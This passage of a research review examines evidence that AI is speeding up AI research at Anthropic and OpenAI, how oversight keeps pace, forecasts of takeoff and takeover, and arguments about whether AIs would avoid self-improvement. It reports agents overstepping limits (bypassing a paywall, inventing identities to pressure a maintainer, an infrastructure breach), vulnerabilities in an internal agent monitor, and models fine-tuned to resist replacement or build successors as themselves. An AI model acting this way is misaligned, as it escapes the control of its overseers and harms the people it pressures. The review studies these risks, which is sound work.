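The adjustment might need to be much larger. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples in a year, and *r*, the return to research effort, is about 1. Six months at two and a half times the normal pace would then use up nine extra months' worth of ideas. To make up for that, researchers would need to be about five times faster again, or roughly 30 times as fast as before. Staff at Anthropic do not report a speedup anywhere near that large. The most likely explanations are that *r* is higher than assumed here, that experiments got more computing power, or that progress has not actually doubled.

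Cotra notes that her tenfold figure fits what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In an earlier METR trial, software developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In a May review, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

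Cotra is right that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger speed-up for researchers. That makes the doubling more surprising, which is some reason to doubt it. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. The evidence for a tenfold gain is not much better than the evidence in the spring for a fourfold one.

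### Why code volume is a weak measure

Anthropic's figures look more dramatic than METR's. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae reported that, according to the company's October securities filing, Claude's share passed 90% in September, and engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

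If both figures count code the same way, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. METR found no comparable jump in progress. Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much eight times as much code would increase research output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. In a standard economic model, research output then rises with the square root of code output, so it grows about 2.8-fold. The estimate changes little if code and other work are closer complements or closer substitutes than the model assumes, because eight is near the value at which those differences cancel out.

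For a 45-fold rise, they no longer cancel. The same square root gives 6.7, but the range of assumptions that gave between 2.75 and 2.9 for an eightfold rise gives from about 3.7 to 12. The code count therefore becomes less informative about research as it grows.

The line count can also rise without any gain in useful work. Developers in METR's trial wrote more lines for the same task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many. Adjusting for this would turn an eightfold increase into a 4.4-fold one, approximately, and reduce the research gain to about two. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming every dependency between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check. His central estimate for the eightfold increase is a research gain of about 2.5.

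The share of research led by AI would be more informative if anyone could measure it well. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it is harder to define what counts as leading research than what counts as writing a line of code. The rise is steep enough that it probably reflects a real change, but the percentages themselves are doubtful.

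Tests on fixed tasks avoid some of these problems, because people cannot drift towards work that AI is good at. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study in which researchers randomly assigned participants to a newer or an older Claude model. Everyone had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with the newer model matched the others' eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This speed-up is relative to the older model, so it comes on top of whatever that model already contributed.

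In a similar test, Anthropic asks each new model to work without human help to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

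In both tests, a program can check the result. The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and asked its models to suggest a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

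METR found a similar gap. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a company's AI runs experiments many times faster but is little help in choosing them, the company will still progress faster, but by much less than its code output suggests.

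### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data show a sharper break than Anthropic's. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's loss record, hoping that developers would adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the 13 models in that record, which OpenAI had tested on a sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

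This does not mean that OpenAI's AI is improving seven times as fast, because loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that their capability scores were 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mostly through other kinds of training. The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier rate was so low.

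In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the break came when OpenAI fixed a problem that had made it hard to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company then applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, close to the date of the break, as two years of research coming to fruition together. This explanation accounts for both the flat stretch and the steep one without any help from AI, although AI may have contributed to the research.

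The measurement has weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it splits text into the pieces that a model predicts, which can shift the score, and the test sample is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Broader capability indices show no matching break. To explain this mismatch, METR offered the hypothesis in December that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since early 2026, but weak evidence of how much of the improvement came from AI.

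### Is the speed-up compounding?

If the speed-up were compounding, the pace would keep rising. METR's main figure cannot show whether this is happening, because it compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after. Successive estimates have risen, from at least 1.5 in a September report on Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later report and then to METR's 1.9. But all three lie within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the increase may only reflect additional data.

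Anthropic's staff polls allow a rough check on whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. The median answer was a fourfold gain in March 2026, and the average was about twelvefold in October. On dprkay's reading of the graph, the capability index was rising by about 29 points a year, or about 17 points over those seven months. A threefold rise over 17 points is about 7% per point. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a self-sustaining loop needs about 15% per point, or about 7% if algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year. Even taking the polls at face value, the loop reaches the threshold only on the most favourable estimate of past progress. The two polls also used different methods, which makes the comparison between them less reliable.

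METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". A partly automated loop can still compound. Cotra takes compounding as the reasonable default and says that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. The public data neither confirm this nor rule it out. They support a faster pace, but information on whether that pace is still rising was redacted.

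### Has oversight sped up too?

Anthropic has sped up code review, which had become a bottleneck when humans did it, by adding an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change before it is merged. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so this is a real gain, but the reviewer may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code, since both belong to the same family. Finding bugs in code is also little help in determining whether the next model will have the goals its makers intend.

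Anthropic reports that its staff are correcting or taking over from Claude less and less often. This could be because Claude's work has improved, or because staff have stopped checking it closely, which would be worrying. Kwa says that with a large enough speed-up, researchers would no longer have time to read any of the code.

Outside oversight is much slower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers the models Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by that date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during those 16 weeks. If it was moving at twice its former pace, it also made as much progress as it would previously have made in about 32 weeks. METR had unusually good access,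 so other outside reviewers would probably have taken longer.

The tests are also becoming less able to detect change. Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August assessment because its most concrete evaluations had begun to saturate, meaning models score too close to the maximum for further gains to show.

Agents have sometimes gone beyond their assigned tasks. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude, without being asked, got around a paywall to collect public vote counts during an internal statistics project. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, another Claude model invented identities to put pressure on a real software maintainer. OpenAI lists a July breach of its own infrastructure, which occurred during a security evaluation, among its reports of misaligned behaviour. Cotra considers METR's findings about Anthropic a much stronger reason to revise estimates of AI risk than the Hugging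 Face attack, an earlier incident named after a website for sharing AI models.

These cases show that agents can get around the limits people set for them, but not how often they do. A company that runs many more agents will see more incidents even if each agent becomes safer. The quality of monitoring is easier to test. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

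The claim that progress has outrun overseers is better supported for people outside the companies, who learn about a model months after it starts work, than for the developers themselves. The developers' staff still choose the research directions and can stop a training run, even if they read less of the code. Judging whether their oversight is keeping pace would require knowing how long changes wait for review, how much of the agents' work a person checks, and how much a company spends on safety as its research speeds up. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic withdrew that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

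## What researchers and forecasters expect

METR's measurements at Anthropic end in October 2026. Whether AI progress will keep speeding up is partly a matter of judgement. Several groups of researchers and forecasters have given their views, but these are hard to compare because they rarely concern the same event.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger conducted in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers using phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through workshops at AI conferences, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They asked specifically for people who might disagree. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies,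 and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 main questions. These covered how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would release such systems or keep them for their own use, and what the risks and remedies might be.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, most often citing a shortage of computing power. At least 11 therefore doubted an explosion but still named automated AI research among the worst risks. Many of them thought it would make every other risk arrive sooner, which could happen even if progress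 were much slower than an explosion.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. A company researcher said that insiders had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. A professor called scepticism part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so people's opinions may affect where they work as well as the other way round.

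Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI than the execution. METR found much the same gap in its own tests a year later.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about release, half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and only four expected public release. According to the study's abstract, 17 of 25 made the looser prediction that companies and governments would increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. Participants were split on "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all favoured more transparency.

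Field and colleagues cite two smaller interview studies. Owen (2024) asked eight researchers which tasks make up AI research and when AI might be able to do them. One forecaster later cited the results as evidence that novelty and open-ended planning matter a lot for speeding up AI research. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers to imagine that AI had fully automated AI research, and to consider where the extra labour would help and what would still limit progress. Because both groups were so small, the researchers' reasons are more informative than a count of their opinions.

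### A forecast of threefold acceleration

A pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The main question concerned *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional computing power. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023, which would make progress at least three times as fast.

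The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Neither group considered success on day-long tasks very informative, since many participants already expected it by 2027.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had become three or ten times as fast. Superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the damage.

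METR calls the results suggestive at best, because the groups were small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, the event is defined precisely enough to check. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by January 1, 2027, so for the event to happen, the acceleration must be nearly under way already. The doubling that METR later estimated at Anthropic would not be enough, even if it lasted and every other company matched it. The two figures use different baselines, however.

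### Clark, Christiano, and Kapoor and colleagues

In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026) gave a 60% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. Clark co-founded Anthropic but says he relied mainly on public information. He describes the milestone at the start of the essay as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and at the end as a frontier model "able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the forecast as a model "fully training its successor".

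These could come true years apart. A model might follow a known recipe and train a copy of itself with no human help, but the copy would be no better than the original. Building a better successor also requires improving the recipe. Clark thinks AI can already automate much of the engineering, perhaps all of it, but is less sure about the research. He argues that most progress in AI comes from patient work, such as enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so even an uncreative AI could advance the field slowly. In May 2026 he said he didn't expect full automation in 2027 because AI had not produced transformative creative insights.

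Clark also writes that if the event has not happened by the end of 2028, that will reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach to AI. But the delay could have other causes. Companies might run short of chips or decide to keep people in charge of research, or governments might stop them.

Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals run things, as humans do today, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

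In an interview published days later (*Paul Christiano*; Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the present course. His takeover figures therefore combine a forecast of speed with a forecast that people will lose control and fail to regain it. Someone could accept the one-in-three estimate and reject his even odds of takeover, or the reverse, since a takeover might not need a rapid intelligence explosion.

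In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. In their example, AI might find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years unless people redesign the trials and the institutions that regulate them. They give no date or probability.

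The view of Kapoor and colleagues is compatible with Clark's forecast. An AI that improves its successor inside one company does not have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt it, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow self-improvement. Their view conflicts more directly with Christiano's, because they regard human institutions as a source of stability, while he expects very capable systems to get around them. Their case is strong for the ordinary economic effects of AI but weaker for a system that is trying to evade control, because slow organisations would also be slow to respond.

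They take recursive self-improvement seriously, but say that most tests of it use tasks where success is easy to verify. In their own first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. This is good evidence that AI could not fully automate research at the time of the tests. It is weaker evidence against Clark's slower route, in which AI improves itself through routine engineering without ever writing a publishable paper.

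### How far to trust these judgements

The interviews show which arguments persuade people who know the subject well, but not what most AI researchers believe. The interviewers recruited from places where people already discuss self-improvement, and about one in seven of those invited agreed to take part. Researchers who thought the idea was not worth an hour's interview were unlikely to be among the 25.

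Definitions also make these views hard to interpret. Field and colleagues told participants that an intelligence explosion would bring "exponential growth in AI capabilities" and eventually need no human help. This definition does not require the growth rate to rise. They defined AI for automating AI research as systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, which includes today's coding agents. Their source for the term had meant AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Christiano's views are hard to track over time because the summary of an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, gives his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 without naming the event.

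AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic and OpenAI can attract investors and customers if people believe their models will soon do research unaided. But that belief also invites regulation, and Anthropic's own safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling of research speed, which gives the company a reason to report less acceleration. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms "right now", a position that is hard to explain as marketing. Academics have interests too, since some fear that taking an intelligence explosion seriously would harm their reputations or funding.

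Recent results suggest that what the companies say shouldn't simply be discounted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. In a late-2025 survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five, but the error is still large. This error gives some reason to adjust the 8% and 20% in METR's pilot upwards, though forecasters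 who underestimate test scores may not underestimate acceleration to the same degree.

Researchers at AI companies see the newest models first, but they may still misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. Developers in METR's early trial were wrong even about whether it had sped them up or slowed them down. Newer tools are much better, so the trial is a poor guide to how much they help, but it still shows that self-reports can be unreliable. One participant in the interview study had suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff now report roughly that increase, but only in informal polls, which are not enough to establish that the milestone has been reached.

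### Checking *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is more detailed than any of these forecasts, and some of its predictions can already be checked. In its scenario, AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened.

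| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research from AI | rising through 2025 | behind schedule |

Overall, they judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. AI reached the predicted programming score late, with Clark reporting 93.9% by May 2026. Their grade for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete depends on which prediction is used. Progress was slightly ahead of a central path from their original model, but only 66% as fast as their published graph predicted, and that graph contained an error.

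The scenario also included a much larger training run than seems to have happened. Its fictional company trains a model called Agent-1 with 200 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo were very unsure, but their best guess was that no leading company had used substantially more computing power to train a model than was used for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. If they are right, AI came fairly close to the predicted pace with less computing power than they had expected it to need.

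The central assumption, that automated research would lead to superintelligence within about a year, has not been tested. In February the authors thought AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it helped in early 2025. By November they had reversed this judgement. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario.

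That conclusion depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR said it would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.24. Under the forecasters' most aggressive model, a factor of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. Such a surprising result is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model, though the forecasters mostly ask what was wrong with the model.

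All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They define it roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Companies are unlikely to face exactly that choice, so people may still disagree at the end of 2027 about whether the forecast came true.

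## The argument that safe self-modification is the real constraint

Some writers think the ability to change an AI and know that the result is safe will limit how fast AI improves, whereas forecasters mostly ask when AI will be able to build a better AI. The engineering version of the argument is that any program can edit itself, but it is hard to know that an edit is an improvement and breaks nothing. The motivational version is that an AI with goals has the same reason to fear a stronger successor as people do, so it won't build one until it can make the successor share its goals.

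### Editing is easy, checking is hard

A ten-line program can open its own file, change a character at random and run the result. Most such changes do nothing useful or crash the program, and a crash is easy to notice. A change that passes every test and then does damage in a situation nobody tested is much worse.

The risk of such damage builds up over many edits. Suppose one edit in a hundred does harm that the checks miss. After 100 edits, the chance that at least one harmful edit has got through is about 63%. For 10,000 edits to carry the same risk, only one in 10,000 could do undetected harm. A faster loop makes more edits in the same time, so it needs better checks to stay as safe as a slow one. If the system can also edit its own checks, one bad edit may let many more through.

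*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, for sufficiently expressive agents, no program can approve every true improvement and nothing else. Any checker for such agents will therefore reject some good changes or accept some bad ones, depending on how strict it is.

Developers who care only about ability can work around much of this by keeping the versions that score best and rolling back the failures. Faults that eventually show up as worse performance may waste time or ruin an expensive training run, but they probably won't stop self-improvement.

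Faults in an AI's goals may never show up in that way. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analyses agents that modify themselves but choose their actions imperfectly, and concludes that their alignment can deteriorate exponentially. For example, an agent could make a slightly bad change to itself and then judge the next change slightly less well, even while its research speeds up. The engineering version is therefore a good reason to expect unchecked self-improvement to go wrong, but a weaker reason to expect it to stop. It would stop only if someone cared about the change in goals and could act on it, as the AI itself does in the motivational version.

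### Gans and the paperclip maker's dilemma

*Embedded Agency* (2019) places a person's problem of building a trustworthy AI in the same family as an AI's problem of building a more intelligent successor. In both cases, the builder has to rely on a system more capable than itself. Researchers had noticed this similarity before anyone used it to predict a slower takeoff.

An AI would share this concern only if it foresaw the effects of changing itself and judged the future by its current goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless only in such an agent. Other agents might swap their goals for easier ones. "Harmless" here means that the agent's goals stay the same, whether or not they are good for people.

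In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) models an AI in this position. He imagines a "jungle" economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker, then adds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. This is a standard example in AI safety of a harmless-sounding goal that becomes dangerous in a very capable system. The AI starts with no power. If it could use resources to gain power directly, and each increase brought in more resources than it used, the AI would keep gaining power until it could take everything from everyone.

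Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI has the same problem with that specialist that people have with AI. The specialist would be stronger, have different aims, and seize the paperclip AI's resources to gain still more power. That would leave no paperclips, so the paperclip AI does better by leaving the specialist off and trading for metal.

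But Gans's AI accepts some kinds of self-improvement. It switches on research AIs because they have no power of their own and it can withhold resources from them. An AI that followed this reasoning might still become far better at research and avoid only seeking power. In practice, research ability and power are hard to separate, because the programming skill that helps an AI do research can also help it break into computers.

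Gans raises the two main objections himself. The first is that the paperclip AI could give the specialist the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. He replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it might go on gathering power just in case. The second is that an AI might improve itself directly while binding its later self to its original goals. Gans has no answer to this objection, and he concedes that the original danger returns if an AI can do this.

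A short forum post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, makes the argument without economics. If people cannot reliably give a capable AI the goals they intend, an AI about as intelligent as a person cannot do so either, and it will know this. The post concludes that a misaligned AI cannot take off quickly unless people build one that can solve alignment. This exception is large because an AI could be better than people at alignment research without sharing their goals.

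### Why copying an objective does not copy goals

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the fullest version of the argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He credits Gans with the only earlier academic paper to examine formally whether an AI would have reason to improve itself, but he considers Gans's assumptions debatable and tries to do without them. He uses "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, without claiming that it has feelings.

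Salib argues that even if an AI copied its *objective function*, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, into the program that trains its successor, the successor would not be guaranteed to have the same goals. Having a formula to copy does seem to give the AI an advantage over people, because human goals are vague and nobody has written them all down.

One difficulty is that the formula may reward an AI only for the paperclips it makes itself. A successor trained on a copy of the formula would then care about its own paperclips and compete with the original for metal. The original could avoid this by giving both systems a shared score, but it may not care about the score. Training reinforces whatever behaviour leads to a high score, so an AI can learn a goal that merely coincided with high scores during training, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Salib compares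 it to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring about food and sex.

An experiment he cites shows the effect on a small scale. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When they put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

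Salib applies the same reasoning to a successor. Suppose an AI earned its rewards by bending metal into paperclips and came to value the bending. It trains a successor with the same reward formula, but the successor finds that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor would be an improvement by that formula, but the original would regard it as a disaster because it uses up metal that could have been bent.

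To prevent this, the original would have to pass on its learned goals. These are spread across billions of weights, and Salib argues that an AI could not copy them into a new system until it could interpret them. He expects learned goals to differ from the formula by default, because many different goals earn the same rewards in training and concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones. Developers also discard AIs that openly chase the score.

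This is the strongest part of the paper, because a new training run does not automatically preserve the old model's goals. But an AI could use more than the original formula to pass on its goals. It could answer millions of questions about its preferences and train its successor on the answers. It could do this without reading its own weights, although the successor might still behave differently in situations the questions did not cover. People face the same problem when they train AI on human judgements.

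### Three abilities in six orders

According to Salib, whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from an improved AI, and aligning that AI with its own goals. The table shows the six possible orders and how dangerous Salib thinks each would be for people.

| Order in which abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order were likely |
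|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves until it recognises the risk, then pauses | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves immediately and never pauses | High | Low |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
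| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

The last two columns differ because Salib asks what would have to be true for alignment or self-improvement to be likely to come first. He argues that alignment would probably come first only if aligning an AI were easier than improving one. People can already improve AI, so in that case they should soon be able to align it too. This makes an AI that can already align its successors less dangerous than it sounds, even though it has no reason to hold back.

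Salib argues similarly that the orders in which alignment comes before recognition of the risk would be likely only if AIs tended to become aligned without anyone trying. That would be bad news if each AI took on the goals of whatever created it, but he finds it hard to see why this would happen reliably. It would be good news if all sufficiently capable AIs arrived at the same moral principles and those principles matched human values.

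His ratings are not entirely consistent. He rates "recognise, align, improve" as low danger and "align, recognise, improve" as high, yet in both cases the AI can align a successor before it can build one, so it would have no reason to wait once it could improve itself. An AI that could improve itself would choose to wait only when alignment comes last.

The last column also depends on alignment being about equally hard for people and for AI. If AIs had some advantage in aligning successors with themselves, they might solve that problem early, before people had solved theirs. The orders in which alignment comes early would then be both likely and dangerous.

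### Why Salib expects alignment to come last

Salib thinks "recognise, improve, align" is by far the most likely order. He assumes AI's general ability rises fairly smoothly, so that AI usually solves easier problems before harder ones. To recognise the risk, an AI needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have conflicting ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs to be able to do AI research beyond the state of the art.

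Alignment looks even harder than making AI more capable. Aligned AIs are apparently a rare kind of capable AI, so a researcher looking for one would probably first find many unsafe ways to make AI more capable. Human abilities fit this ranking. Most people can understand why a more intelligent AI might be dangerous, a small number can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly the ability of an average person, "at least if the AIs have any say". The AIs would understand the danger of building something stronger and would wait until they could do it safely. Meanwhile, people would be working on alignment at roughly the same level of ability. If people solved it first, they could align the existing AIs, which would then build only successors that were good for people.

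When he wrote the paper, GPT-4 could already explain the risk but was not yet good at AI research, which fits the order he proposed. His prediction that AI progress would level off has held up less well since 2024. AI now does a growing share of AI research while alignment remains unsolved, yet progress has continued, and at Anthropic it has probably sped up.

Salib could fairly reply that the AIs have had little say, since people still decide what to train. But models that can explain why an AI should fear its successor routinely help build successors. Recognising the risk is evidently not enough to stop an AI from helping, so Salib's argument also has to assume that the AI has stable goals and acts to protect them.

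### Whether AIs care about their goals

Some philosophers deny that rationality would make an AI protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. If they are right, an AI could let its goals change without being irrational, which weakens the claim that any sufficiently intelligent AI must resist creating a successor that might not share its goals. But training could still lead an AI to protect its goals, so we also need to know how actual models behave.

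Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested how a model's response to replacement or shutdown depends on what it regards as itself. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on short dialogues that defined "I" in different ways, such as the model's exact weights, its goal, or its whole family of past and future versions. Although the dialogues expressed no preferences or intentions, models that learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace those weights. These models usually accepted a shutdown if an identical copy would take over their work, but rarely if an unrelated model would.

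In a further test, the models chose among written options in a scenario where they controlled the building of a successor. The unmodified models left the successor to the human operator 96% of the time, while some of the fine-tuned versions built it as their own continuation in 43% to 48% of cases. The test does not show what the models would do with real control over a training run. Still, it suggests that the motive Salib relies on is mostly absent by default and fairly easy to create by accident.

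The results also suggest that an AI with a strong sense of self might not fear improvement. An AI that identified with its exact weights would see a retrained model as someone else, but one that identified with its model family would see the next version as itself, even if that version had different goals. In Salib's argument, an AI holds back from improving itself because it cares about its goals, but AIs may care more about other things.

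### Faster chips, more copies and better tools

An AI might become much more powerful without changing its goals, by running on faster chips, making copies of itself, or acquiring better tools and records. Critics raised this objection soon after Salib published his argument, and it is probably the most damaging one to his predicted plateau.

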